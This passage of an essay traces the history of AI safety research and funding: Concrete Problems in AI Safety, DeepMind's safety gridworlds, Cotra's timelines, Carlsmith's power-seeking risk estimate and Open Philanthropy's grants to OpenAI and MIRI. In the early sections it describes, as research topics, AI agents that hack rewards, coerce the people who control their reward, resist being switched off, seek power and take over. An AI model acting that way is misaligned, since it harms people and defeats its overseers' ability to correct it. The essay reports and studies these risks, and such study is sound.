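| Distributional shift | Wash an office pet with soap, never having met one | A speech recogniser has to know when it is unsure about noisy or accented speech |

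Side effects are a good example of what the authors gained by being concrete. Suppose that a designer wants the robot to do its job without disturbing anything else. The designer could subtract a penalty for change from its reward:

score = *R* − *λ* · *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀)

Here *R* is the reward for cleaning, *d* measures how far the office's current state, *s*ᵢ, is from its initial state, *s*₀, and *λ* is the weight of the penalty. A robot with this score would resist every change, including those made by people. If someone moved a chair, the robot would have a reason to move it back.

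The designer might instead compare the office with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But doing nothing can cause harm, for instance when the robot is holding a heavy box. Another option is to penalise the robot's influence over its surroundings, as measured by information theory. By that measure, a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts for only one bit, because the robot can either press it or not. The penalty could even lead the robot to smash a vase to remove its ability to smash it later. MIRI had long argued that goals leave things out, and the paper gave machine learning researchers specific fixes to try and explained how each could fail.

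Amodei and colleagues kept much of MIRI's argument in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", although their main example was an office cleaning robot. They wrote that a wrong objective could lead to harmful results "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data", so making the system more intelligent would not fix the problem. They also discussed wireheading, in which an agent takes control of the mechanism that produces its reward. They noted that if a person is part of that mechanism, the agent has an incentive to coerce or harm that person.

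"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" dropped MIRI's claim that people might not get a second chance to correct a flawed AI. It said that designers could often correct such problems as they went along in the relatively simple systems of 2016, though this might become harder. The possibility that an agent would resist being switched off, which is central to MIRI's case, gets only one remark, about "an interesting problem in its own right". Two of the paper's other topics, safe exploration and distributional shift, had large technical literatures and owed MIRI little. The paper restated MIRI's argument only in part, since it also surveyed machine learning and drew on informal essays by Christiano and one of his co-authors.

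*Concrete Problems* says in two sentences that MIRI had studied some of the same issues "at a more philosophical level" and had not focused much on modern machine learning. That was a fair description of most of MIRI's work, but in 2016 Taylor presented a new MIRI research agenda on machine learning at a conference for effective altruists, which she described in *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. *Concrete Problems* thanks her for helpful discussions. Taylor later credited effective altruists with interpretive labour, some of which she had done herself while at MIRI.

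### Who wrote it, and what readers made of it

Not all six authors were effective altruists. Karnofsky (2016), who announced the paper in a post of the same title, wrote that four of them were "friends and technical advisors" of Open Philanthropy. Amodei and Steinhardt were two of its science advisers, according to Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and Christiano also advised it. Advising Open Philanthropy did not by itself make someone an effective altruist, and nothing comparable ties John Schulman of OpenAI or Dan Mané of Google to the movement. The acknowledgements show how close the circles were, since they include Karnofsky, Beckstead and Ord as well as Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI.

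The authors wanted to distance themselves from earlier discussion of AI safety. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, called most of it "very hypothetical and speculative". They had reason to think that their colleagues would listen only if they did so. That August, the Future of Life Institute (2016) released an interview with Amodei in which the host was puzzled by researchers who wanted talks about AI to cover only short-term issues.

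The approach worked with this audience. *Concrete AI Safety Problems*, course notes from Simon Fraser University, begins with an AI that kills everyone to make paperclips from their atoms. The lecturer says many people find such ideas closer to science fiction than to science, then moves on to the example of the cleaning robot.

A team at DeepMind also took up the invitation to experiment. For *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), it built small grid worlds that tested how agents handled side effects, reward hacking, distributional shift and safe exploration. Agents could see a reward, but some worlds also had a hidden score that measured what the designers wanted. Two standard learning algorithms became good at earning the visible reward but failed the tests with a hidden score. The team had expected this, because neither algorithm had any mechanism for guessing what the reward left out. The result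 was closer to a demonstration than a discovery. The team also tested whether an agent interferes with attempts to interrupt it, so within 18 months of *Concrete Problems*, researchers were experimenting on part of what that paper had treated as marginal.

Ngo thinks that the field lost a lot in gaining this acceptance. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* quotes him as saying that it gave up clarity about AGI for "conformity to the ML ontology", meaning that researchers came to describe everything in machine learning terms. In *What just happened?* he calls the resulting style of work "pragmatic alignment" and argues that it helped the leading companies pursue AGI in the name of safety.

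His complaint is partly fair, because a researcher who learned the subject from the cleaning robot example would know why objectives go wrong but might never encounter the argument that a sufficiently capable system would prevent anyone from fixing them. But calling this conformity is harsh. Amodei, Steinhardt and Christiano had debated MIRI for years and did not accept that argument in MIRI's form. They left out a claim they doubted and kept mostly what could be tested.

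### How Cotra got a date from the brain

By 2020 effective altruists were also making their own estimates of when dangerous AI might arrive and how likely it was to end in disaster. These estimates were closer to rival answers to MIRI's questions than to restatements of its views.

Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, asked in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) when somebody would be able to afford the computation needed to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her draft ran to more than 200 pages, and few people read all of it. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, later summarised the method.

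Cotra began by estimating how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. She measured this in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Nobody knew the amount, so she used the human brain as a guide. She made several guesses about what the brain's "training" might correspond to and gave each a weight.

| Anchor | Idea | Typical estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
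|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized neural network that gets quick feedback | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network with slower feedback | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network with very slow feedback | 10³⁷ | 20% |
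| Evolution | All the activity of nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% was for the possibility that all of these were too low.

For the neural networks, the estimate is roughly the product of the computation that the network does in the time it takes to process a second's worth of human experience, the number of training examples it needs, and the length of each example in such seconds, called the "horizon". A network that predicts the next word gets feedback almost immediately, while one that learns to run a company might need months of experience for a single lesson. Cotra considered horizons from one second to a billion seconds, or about 32 years, and regarded the horizon as her largest source of uncertainty.

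She then estimated how fast the necessary computation would become affordable. Better algorithms would halve the necessary computation every two to three years, and the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years. After 2025, the money developers were willing to spend would double every two years, up to 1% of the output of the world's largest economy. Together, these trends would multiply the computation a project could afford, adjusted for better algorithms, by about 2.5 each year.

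If the largest project in 2025 could afford 10²⁷ FLOP, the medium-horizon anchor would require about 30 million times as much. At this rate, developers would reach that amount in about 19 years, in 2044. Cotra also assumed that each trend would eventually level off, which makes the date later. She repeated this calculation for a range of estimates under each anchor and took a weighted average of the results. The model gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

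The date depends heavily on the anchors. The lifetime and evolution estimates differ by a factor of ten trillion, a gap the trends would take more than 30 years to cover. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, recalls going through Cotra's spreadsheet at the time, changing each number he disagreed with and getting a median of about 2030. When a critic suggested that he had chosen numbers to fit his intuition, he answered that working with the model had changed his intuition. Both may be true. People could use the model to trace a disagreement to particular numbers, but not to decide which numbers to believe.

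Yudkowsky rejected the method altogether. He argued in 2021 that the amount of computation a brain uses is a poor guide to what a very different design would need. He also cited an old joke that forecasters always put human-level AI 30 years away, which is where Cotra had put it. According to Alexander's account in *Bio Anchors*, Yudkowsky predicted that two years before the end of the world someone would publish another biological estimate of 30 years. Cotra's side replied that training one huge model by brute force was only one route to transformative AI, and that her figure was a soft upper limit because somebody might find a quicker one.

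The blogger Scott Alexander explained both Cotra's position and Yudkowsky's in *Biological Anchors* (2022), an essay on Astral Codex Ten. When LessWrong's editors chose essays for a book, they printed Alexander's essay instead of Cotra's report and Yudkowsky's reply.

Cotra recalled in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* that the 2050 median had been close to her overall view in 2020. By August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, she had moved her median to about 2040, which still looks late as of 2026.

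### How Carlsmith got to 5%

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Open Philanthropy who later joined Anthropic, estimated how likely disaster was. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he restated the argument about power-seeking agents as six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The premises concern systems with advanced abilities that make plans and understand their situation well enough to see how power would help them.

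| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of the systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
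| This grows until humanity permanently loses control | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, then raised his estimate to more than 10% in May 2022.

Carlsmith kept the parts of MIRI's case that *Concrete Problems* had left out, including the pursuit of power by AI systems and the permanent loss of human control. MIRI had made catastrophe seem nearly inevitable, whereas Carlsmith set out a series of premises, each of which might be false, so readers who disagreed could say which ones they rejected.

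Yudkowsky considers this chain a clear example of what he calls the multiple stage fallacy, in which someone estimates an event's probability by breaking it into many stages, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying. The result is small almost regardless of the event. In August 2015, for example, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination. A 50% chance at each stage gave Trump about a 2% chance of winning the nomination, which he went on to win.

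Yudkowsky accepts that the probabilities of the stages can be multiplied, but says people rarely do it properly. They hesitate to give any stage a probability close to 100%. They forget that if the early stages happen, the later ones are probably more likely too. They also leave out other routes to the same outcome.

It is hard to show from the structure alone that Carlsmith made all these mistakes. He made his probabilities conditional, and six premises need not produce a low answer. At 90% each, they give 53%. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, reviewed the report premise by premise and put the probability above 75%. He and Carlsmith differed mostly in their judgements about AI, particularly how hard it is to build safe systems and whether people could contain a failure. If Carlsmith had given 80% instead of 40% to each of those two premises, his answer would have been about 21%.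 Still, he doubled his estimate within about a year, which suggests he came to see his first numbers as too low.

### Did these reports control the money?

Yudkowsky's larger charge is that mistaken views controlled funding. He believes that Open Philanthropy and effective altruists generally, especially those in Oxford, were badly wrong about when AI would arrive and how likely it was to end in ruin, and that the movement promoted these views at the expense of better ones. He takes Cotra's timeline of 30 years and Carlsmith's risk estimate of 5% as typical. He remembers Open Philanthropy's staff telling him in person that the two reports represented its outlook, and that MIRI should address those premises if it wanted a grant.

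MIRI also had to do interpretive labour, if he remembers correctly. Van Nostrand observed that lower-status people usually do more of this work for higher-status people than the reverse. Effective altruists were an exception when they studied the blog posts of MIRI, a small institute, but once they had the money, MIRI had to learn their language.

Yudkowsky compares the situation to a sinking ship on which he is shouting for the passengers to get into the lifeboats. A man in a much more expensive suit stands up and says that, in his expert analysis, the ship has a 10% chance of taking on enough water to sink within a week.

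He asked effective altruists to prove him wrong. They would have to show that, before ChatGPT, either people who expected AGI in less than 30 years or put the chance of ruin above 10% had controlled substantial funding, or Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind such views. Evidence that Open Philanthropy had allowed its staff to disagree among themselves would not be enough.

The replies most weakened Yudkowsky's claim about Oxford. In 2017 eight people at the Future of Humanity Institute, not including Bostrom, each drew a curve for the chance of AGI by a given year, without seeing the others' curves. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The median of these is 2034, which was 17 years away. Ord's own median that year was about 15 years away. Eight people are a small sample, but they worked at the institution that best fits Yudkowsky's description,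 and only two of them gave medians more than 30 years away.

The Oxford researchers are less of a counterexample on the chance of ruin. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI over the next century at 10%, which is at the edge of the range that Yudkowsky called too low. The Oxford researchers also did not control Open Philanthropy's grants.

There is less evidence about Open Philanthropy itself. Cotra had asked people not to circulate her draft widely, partly because its conclusions did not yet reflect the organisation's "institutional view". One participant in the discussion recalled that close advisers had expected AGI in 10 to 20 years, and that people around the organisation generally expected it sooner than the report's estimate. Yudkowsky had said in advance that this kind of evidence would not change his mind. He was asking about the people who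 approved the grants, and none of the replies identified a large grant based on the more alarming views.

These estimates matter because Open Philanthropy had, as Alexander wrote, "probably the majority of money in the field". A 5% chance of catastrophe is no reason to neglect AI, and Open Philanthropy spent more on it than anyone else. But the estimates would have made more difference to the kind of work it supported. A funder who expects advanced AI in 30 years, with fairly good odds of avoiding catastrophe, can pay for patient research and for training new people, while one who expects it in ten years with bad odds has more reason to back a campaign to stop its development.

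It is also unclear that MIRI offered the better alternative, since it could have been right about the danger but wrong about how to use a larger budget. Wei Dai, an early contributor to LessWrong, pointed out that around 2013 MIRI had planned to have a small team, perhaps with only one philosopher, build a self-improving Friendly AI. He argued that more money in 2016 would have gone towards that plan. Ngo questioned whether MIRI still had the plan by then, and added that it would have failed gracefully because the team meant to solve the theory before building anything. Dai's evidence about 2016 was partly indirect, and included what he remembered Taylor telling him.

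### Did effective altruists soften the message?

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and MacAskill criticised it in a short review that more than 100,000 people saw on social media. Rob Bensinger of MIRI took the review to mean that MacAskill thought alignment was going well and the leading companies were sensible. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told Bensinger he had misread it. MacAskill had called the risk of an AI takeover "enormously important", and Shlegeris understood MacAskill to put it at perhaps 5%.

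Bensinger admitted that he had been overconfident, but partly blamed MacAskill for being "cagey or spin-y". Bensinger had taken "enormously important" for a polite phrase that could fit a risk of one in 10,000. Shlegeris thought the review was clear enough. He added that the book's authors had chosen to defend their most extreme claim, that disaster was overwhelmingly likely, and could hardly complain when a reviewer replied to it.

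Bensinger made the accusation much more broadly in 2026. He wrote that effective altruists tended to be "strategic and game-playing" about what they said, and that they used a show of modesty to dismiss conclusions they disliked. He named Amodei and a group of people around Open Philanthropy. He said they expected AI to become vastly superhuman but treated it as unscientific to discuss dangers that nobody could observe yet. He also said they played down their worries to avoid looking alarmist, hoping to save their influence for later.

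He thought ordinary scientists would have done better in their place. Most scientists are bad at political games and know it, so they would have been more likely to say what frightened them. Engineers normally expect the builder to show that a bridge is safe, rather than the public to prove that it will fall.

Alexander replied that the accused had said alarming things in public many times. Karnofsky had put the chance of doom at 50% and called the situation "terrifying". He said that if everyone thought as he did, the world would probably pause AI development and demand a very strong case for safety before going on. Amodei had given a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly" and wished for another five to ten years before AGI. Neither said that every plan except a pause was hopeless, but Alexander thought this was because neither believed it.

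This is a good answer to the charge that Karnofsky and Amodei hid their fears, but weaker evidence that they shared MIRI's. According to Shlegeris, Amodei sincerely puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 5%. His 25% has to cover other disasters as well, and Alexander thought Amodei worried a good deal about permanent dictatorship. Someone who heard only the 25% figure could easily think Amodei agreed with Yudkowsky much more than he does.

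Shlegeris also objected that Bensinger had lumped together people with different views. Researchers such as Cotra and Carlsmith had spent years thinking through dangers that nobody could yet observe, so the accusation of refusing to speculate did not fit them. He thought the accusation fit Anthropic's leaders better.

Bensinger apologised for blurring the two groups and for sounding harsher than he intended. He had estimated a roughly 55% chance that effective altruism had reduced the risk from AI. He stood by his criticism of the movement's culture but was unsure how much to blame Open Philanthropy, Oxford, or MIRI and the rationalists. Alexander withdrew a claim that MIRI was deliberately undermining other safety advocates. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought that the people a level below Amodei, Moskovitz and the head of Coefficient Giving had more reasonable beliefs than those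 at the top.

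## Why did Open Philanthropy fund OpenAI, and what did MIRI receive?

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $500,000. Seven months later it recommended a grant 60 times as large to OpenAI, a nonprofit laboratory little more than a year old that was trying to build the kind of AI MIRI feared. (Strictly speaking, Open Philanthropy recommended grants and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, paid for most of them.)

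### The OpenAI grant

The grant gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, at $10 million a year, to spend as it liked. Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other member, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. In its announcement, Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that it expected the main benefits to come from this partnership "rather than simply from contributing funding". It thought the money alone would probably do some good, but that was not why it made the grant.

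A few laboratories employed the best researchers and were openly trying to build transformative AI. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if they succeeded within 20 years, they would have far more influence over the outcome than any group that only studied the risks. It concluded that a funder who wanted safety research to flourish should form a close relationship with one of these laboratories. OpenAI and DeepMind were the best candidates. OpenAI was also in San Francisco, like Open Philanthropy, and its leaders seemed to share the funder's values.

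Open Philanthropy and OpenAI had not always agreed. When OpenAI launched, it emphasized distributing AI widely, which Open Philanthropy thought could either reduce the risks of AI or make them worse. By 2017 Open Philanthropy knew of no clear disagreement between them, though it expected that some might appear.

Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and good basic research. Open Philanthropy would review the partnership informally each year and more thoroughly at the end, when it would ask whether the partnership had changed anything OpenAI did.

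Open Philanthropy expected the size of the grant to surprise readers. It said explaining its full thinking would be "prohibitively difficult", but it was willing to spend a lot on a relatively small chance of a very large effect. That sounds like the argument Karnofsky had rejected as Pascal's mugging in 2012, though this grant did buy something definite, a seat on the board of a leading laboratory.

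OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy came back with the larger proposal.

### The shared house

The announcement ended by disclosing that Dario Amodei and Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Dario's sister, Daniela. She joined OpenAI the following year.

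These ties matter because Open Philanthropy relied heavily on its technical advisers when it judged OpenAI to be one of the two most promising laboratories, and two of those advisers worked at OpenAI. It had also consulted other AI laboratories and safety organisations. Nothing in the public record shows that friendship or family decided the grant, and Karnofsky and Amodei had been discussing AI risk since at least 2011. But an outsider could not tell how much of Open Philanthropy's confidence in OpenAI came from independent evidence and how much came from people close to Karnofsky.

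### How much was $30 million to OpenAI?

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, its founders and other backers announced pledges of $1 billion. Against that figure, $30 million is 3%.

OpenAI never received most of the $1 billion. It later put the donations it had received as a nonprofit at about $130.5 million, and Open Philanthropy's $30 million was 23% of that. In 2017 OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, about a quarter of its expenses, which implies total spending of roughly $32 million. Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year would have covered nearly a third of that.

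### The review of MIRI's research

Open Philanthropy had examined MIRI much more closely before giving it much less money. For the 2016 grant, it asked MIRI for five of its best recent results. Four were about logical uncertainty, or how to assign probabilities to statements that a calculation could settle but that would take too much computation to check. Someone who has not worked out the trillionth digit of pi might give a 10% chance that it is a seven, although the answer is already fixed. The fifth was about how a program can reason reliably about programs like itself.

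Technical advisers Christiano, Steinhardt, Olah and Dario Amodei reviewed the work. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, who ran its grantmaking on AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda, and everyone involved at Open Philanthropy then met for a day to compare impressions.

The reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", apart from the paper on self-reasoning programs, which one of them admired. Open Philanthropy summarized its advisers' view by comparing the five results to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers also agreed strongly that the research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI came from deep learning within 20 years. That objection has held up, since deep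 learning has produced all the leading systems of 2026.

There are reasons to discount the verdict a little. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would be unimpressed, whether or not the work was good, unless they had far more time to discuss it. At Open Philanthropy's request, the selection of papers also favoured newer staff, partly to avoid older papers that Christiano might have helped to write. The four advisers had just published *Concrete Problems* together, so the people judging MIRI's work had a competing idea of the field. But Christiano, who had thought about these questions the longest, was the most favourable of the four.

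Open Philanthropy thought it could defend any sum from nothing to $1.5 million a year, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. Open Philanthropy chose $500,000, partly because it might be wrong about the research and partly because MIRI had done other useful things. MIRI had been writing about the alignment problem in depth since 2001, when hardly anyone else was, and had drawn capable people into the field. Some of the money was to thank MIRI's staff for the time they had spent on the review. But Open Philanthropy also complained that MIRI's undiplomatic style had made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem.

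It also described MIRI as part of the effective altruism community and "particularly well-aligned with our values". Taylor therefore draws a sharper contrast between effective altruists and MIRI than the main funder did in 2016.

### Dewey's 10%

In mid-2017 Dewey explained his own doubts in *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work*. “Highly reliable agent design” was MIRI’s name for its attempt to describe, completely and from first principles, how an AI system should reason and make decisions. Dewey understood the case for this work to be that without such a description, people will make many mistakes in designing an advanced AI, that even small mistakes could be catastrophic, and that nobody may be able to step in afterwards.

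Dewey accepted much of this but doubted that the research would produce a description anyone could use. He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms had helped to fix or design a real AI system, and few AI researchers had become advocates of the approach. He gave it about a 20% chance of significantly helping to build aligned AI if the theory matured and little other alignment research took place. But Christiano and others were researching how to train systems to reason in ways that people approve of. If that worked, there would be little need for MIRI's theory, so Dewey lowered his estimate to about 10%.

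He was cautious about treating the lack of academic supporters as evidence. Few professional philosophers had taken up MIRI's work on decision theory either, yet he was fairly sure it was an important advance, mostly from talking to the handful who had studied it closely. He had no comparable reason to overrule the AI researchers.

MIRI replied that it feared early mistakes that are easy to make and very hard to undo. Its example was the programming language C, whose designers chose in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. The decision looked small but was still causing security holes decades later. Another commenter suspected that Christiano's approach looked better only because fewer people had tried to find fault with it. Christiano answered that his ideas were concrete enough to write as code, which made them easier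 to criticise, and that MIRI would eventually meet many of the same problems.

A 10% chance of being very useful is a good reason to pay for some research, especially if no other funder will. Dewey concluded that MIRI was already about the right size and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

### The grants side by side

A few months later, in October 2017, Open Philanthropy did fund MIRI's growth, with a grant of $3.75 million over three years. One reason it gave was that an outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for handling logical uncertainty. The other was that it had by then made more grants in the field, so a large one to MIRI would no longer look like a special endorsement. Most of Open Philanthropy's advisers remained sceptical.

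A committee set the size of the next two general grants by combining its members' judgements. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2019 that it saw the pros and cons much as before.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Period | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 | 1 year | Past contributions and uncertainty, despite doubts about the research |
| March 2017 | OpenAI | $30,000,000 | 3 years | The partnership and board seat |
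| October 2017 | MIRI | $3,750,000 | 3 years | A strong outside review, and less worry about seeming to endorse MIRI |
| 2018 | MIRI | $150,000 | Stipends of a few months | Helping programmers to move into AI safety |
| February 2019 | MIRI | $2,652,500 | 2 years | The committee |
| February 2020 | MIRI | $7,703,750 | 2 years | The committee |

The five grants to MIRI add up to about $14.8 million, just under half of what OpenAI received in a single grant. The last included $1.46 million from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, who had partnered with Open Philanthropy. Without Delo's share, the total is about $13.3 million. MIRI (2020) later added a note that Open Philanthropy had ended the partnership. Open Philanthropy also sent smaller sums through MIRI to AI Impacts, a separate research project, including $100,000 in 2018 and $50,000 in 2020.

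The 2020 grant, together with what remained of the 2019 grant, gave MIRI $4.38 million a year, which MIRI (2020) put at roughly 60% of its expected budget. Open Philanthropy was therefore paying for most of MIRI's research despite doubting it. This does not answer Yudkowsky's complaint that MIRI had to argue on Open Philanthropy's terms, and if anything it helps explain why he felt it so strongly.

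### "Surprisingly expensive"

Ben Hoffman, a blogger in the rationalist community, saw a problem in the low price of Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board, which some people in 2017 considered a bargain. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), he argued that if $30 million meant little to an organisation with $1 billion in pledges, OpenAI must be getting something else for the seat, and that this was an endorsement. With the best-known funder of AI safety as a partner and material supporter, OpenAI could present itself as a safety project. By Hoffman's count, the grant was also larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, which made the safety organisations look less important than OpenAI.

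Hoffman's premise looks weaker now that the donations OpenAI actually received are known, because $30 million did matter a good deal to OpenAI. But this doesn't refute the second half of his argument, since OpenAI could have wanted both the money and the endorsement.

Hoffman made a broader charge in *Effective altruism is self-recommending*, also in 2017. It opens with a three-year-old whose parents gave her a chart for stickers earned by good behaviour. One morning they found her covering it with stickers, apparently expecting them to be proud. Hoffman thought effective altruism had started to treat money and trust the same way. GiveWell had won its reputation by checking charities in public. Donors then trusted the same people with larger sums and with projects that were harder to check, and the movement counted the growing sums as success before anyone knew the results. Hoffman compared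 this to a confidence game, in which people trust a scheme because other people already do.

The replies were mixed. Van Nostrand, who disclosed a friendship with the person most closely linking OpenAI and Open Philanthropy, thought Hoffman was making too much of the social side of the deal. On LessWrong, one commenter said in the grant's favour that Karnofsky had at least not written OpenAI a blank cheque. Another replied that the problem was the partnership itself, not who sat on the board. Others defended GiveWell's record. It had openly admitted that VillageReach, a health charity it once ranked at the top, no longer belonged there, and they took this as evidence that GiveWell was not deceiving donors.

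That defence works better for GiveWell than for Open Philanthropy. At a research event in New York in May 2017, Karnofsky described Open Philanthropy's approach as almost the opposite of GiveWell's. According to the transcript (Open Philanthropy, 2017), he recommended building a network of trusted people and backing projects that made sense to them, even when nobody could quickly write a case that would convince outsiders. This is a sensible way to give money, since many good projects would never win a public vote, but outsiders have to take the results on trust, which was Hoffman's complaint.

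### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, after his wife and brother-in-law helped found Anthropic. In January 2023, about five weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Dwarkesh Patel asked him on the Dwarkesh Podcast whether the grant had done harm. Karnofsky called the question highly debatable. He agreed that faster AI progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and probably cared more about the risks than whatever company would have taken its place.

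He also argued that even someone who thought OpenAI had made the world worse could approve of the grant, because much of its purpose was to give Open Philanthropy a part in early decisions. More generally, he said that funders should work hard to foresee harm and then accept that some side effects will surprise them.

This defence is hard to test without knowing what Karnofsky did on the board. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Moskovitz wrote that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and pressed the other leaders to spend time on them. Another user remembered Cotra saying that the seat had led to good changes, which she could not describe because of a confidentiality agreement. Cotra may well be right, but outsiders cannot check her claim.

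Moskovitz also disputed the idea that OpenAI had sold the seat. He wrote that large early backers often get one, and that Altman had welcomed Open Philanthropy to join but would not have minded if it declined. He thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round sooner and created its for-profit arm earlier. He put the chance that it would never have started at "effectively 0%". He is clearly right about that, since OpenAI was already running when the grant came, but most critics worried instead that the money and the endorsement helped it move faster.

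### Who should answer for it?

The argument became angrier in May 2024. Several of OpenAI's leading safety researchers had just left, and reporters had learned that the company pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. A LessWrong user argued that nobody who helped recommend the 2017 grant should have a say in AI safety decisions again, and named Karnofsky and Christiano. The user said that OpenAI was putting capabilities ahead of safety, and that anyone could have predicted this because people seldom turn down great wealth and power. The user also argued that leaders who face no consequences for their mistakes will keep making them, and that Open Philanthropy could have used the same money to run an organisation of MIRI's 2017 size for about a decade.

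Shlegeris replied that the grant had been meant to buy influence rather than to speed OpenAI up, so the critic had to show that it was obviously a bad bet in 2017, not just that OpenAI had turned out badly. He pointed out that when the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, prediction market prices had suggested that Altman might well stay out. He argued that if Altman had stayed out, the same critics might now be praising the grant.

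Other people attacked the strategy of working for safety from inside the companies. One said they had opposed it since 2018 because the incentives would defeat it. Another cited Karnofsky's answer to a 2022 question about OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements. He had said that he didn't know whether the company used them and had not signed one himself. The critic thought Karnofsky, who had left the board by then but still had plenty of contacts, could have found out.

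Much of the thread was about how to judge leaders. One argument was that people who lose their positions whenever a bold decision fails will stop making bold decisions, and nobody will punish them for the opportunities they miss. One participant suggested asking how the leaders had treated their critics at the time. Another wanted a blame-free inquiry like those airlines and hospitals hold after accidents. The objection was that such inquiries work inside an organisation with someone in charge, and it was unclear whom Karnofsky or Christiano had to answer to.

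The demand to exclude everyone involved relies too much on hindsight. In 2017 OpenAI was a nonprofit with no investors to satisfy, and it didn't set up its for-profit arm until 2019. The critics have a better case against how Open Philanthropy made the decision. When it gave MIRI $500,000, it published a section on risks and reservations. Its announcement of the $30 million for OpenAI has no such section, and doesn't discuss whether the grant might speed up AI or what Open Philanthropy would do if OpenAI's aims changed. Those questions were foreseeable, and Hoffman had raised the issue of the endorsement within weeks.

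In practice nobody was excluded. Karnofsky went to Anthropic, and Christiano later joined the board and the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI.

### How much of the field depended on one funder?

There is no agreed figure for Open Philanthropy's share of AI safety funding. Alexander guessed in 2022 that it had most of the money in the field, and the grants to MIRI show how much even an organisation with its own theory and donors could depend on it. Its share would be smaller if the total included the safety research that AI companies pay their own staff to do.

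Open Philanthropy also did not have full control over the money it directed. In late 2024 a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum estimated that Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced across all its causes, or some $600 million a year. In practice, getting a grant therefore depended on what Moskovitz and Tuna were willing to support. Muehlhauser said the 95% figure was wrong, particularly for his AI governance team. The critic accepted that it might be much lower for that team, so the two may have disagreed less than they seemed to.

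Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog (2024), had started that discussion to correct what he saw as misconceptions. He said in *lukeprog's Quick takes* that Open Philanthropy turned down most of the projects it saw, often because another funder suited them better, and that a refusal did not mean it thought the work was bad. His team advised more than 20 other philanthropists and had helped move tens of millions of dollars from them in the past year. Some organisations preferred money from donors without Open Philanthropy's past or present connections to AI companies.

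He wrote that most of its AI safety money went to training people and to basic research. It spent almost no time promoting particular policies itself, but it funded many groups that did, and those groups often disagreed with one another. When someone pressed him, he confirmed that Good Ventures did not see itself as the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy on AI policy. His team looked for other donors for that work, and he said it had run short of promising projects before it ran short of money.

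Muehlhauser, who had sat on Anthropic's board until earlier that year, also wrote that the leading AI companies were creating "enormous risks to humanity" and that their precautions were inadequate. In a later post he said that, based on his own reasoning, he had thought since 2010 that building superintelligence under anything like current conditions would probably kill or disempower everyone. He was less sure when he took other people's opinions into account. This is some evidence against Yudkowsky's view that grantmakers were complacent, but Muehlhauser published it well after ChatGPT's release, too late to meet Yudkowsky's challenge.

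In a November 2025 newsletter, Open Philanthropy (2025) promoted an essay by its chief executive, Alexander Berger, and its director of partnerships, Liz Givens, on why AI safety needed more philanthropic funders.

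## What did safety-minded researchers build at OpenAI and DeepMind?

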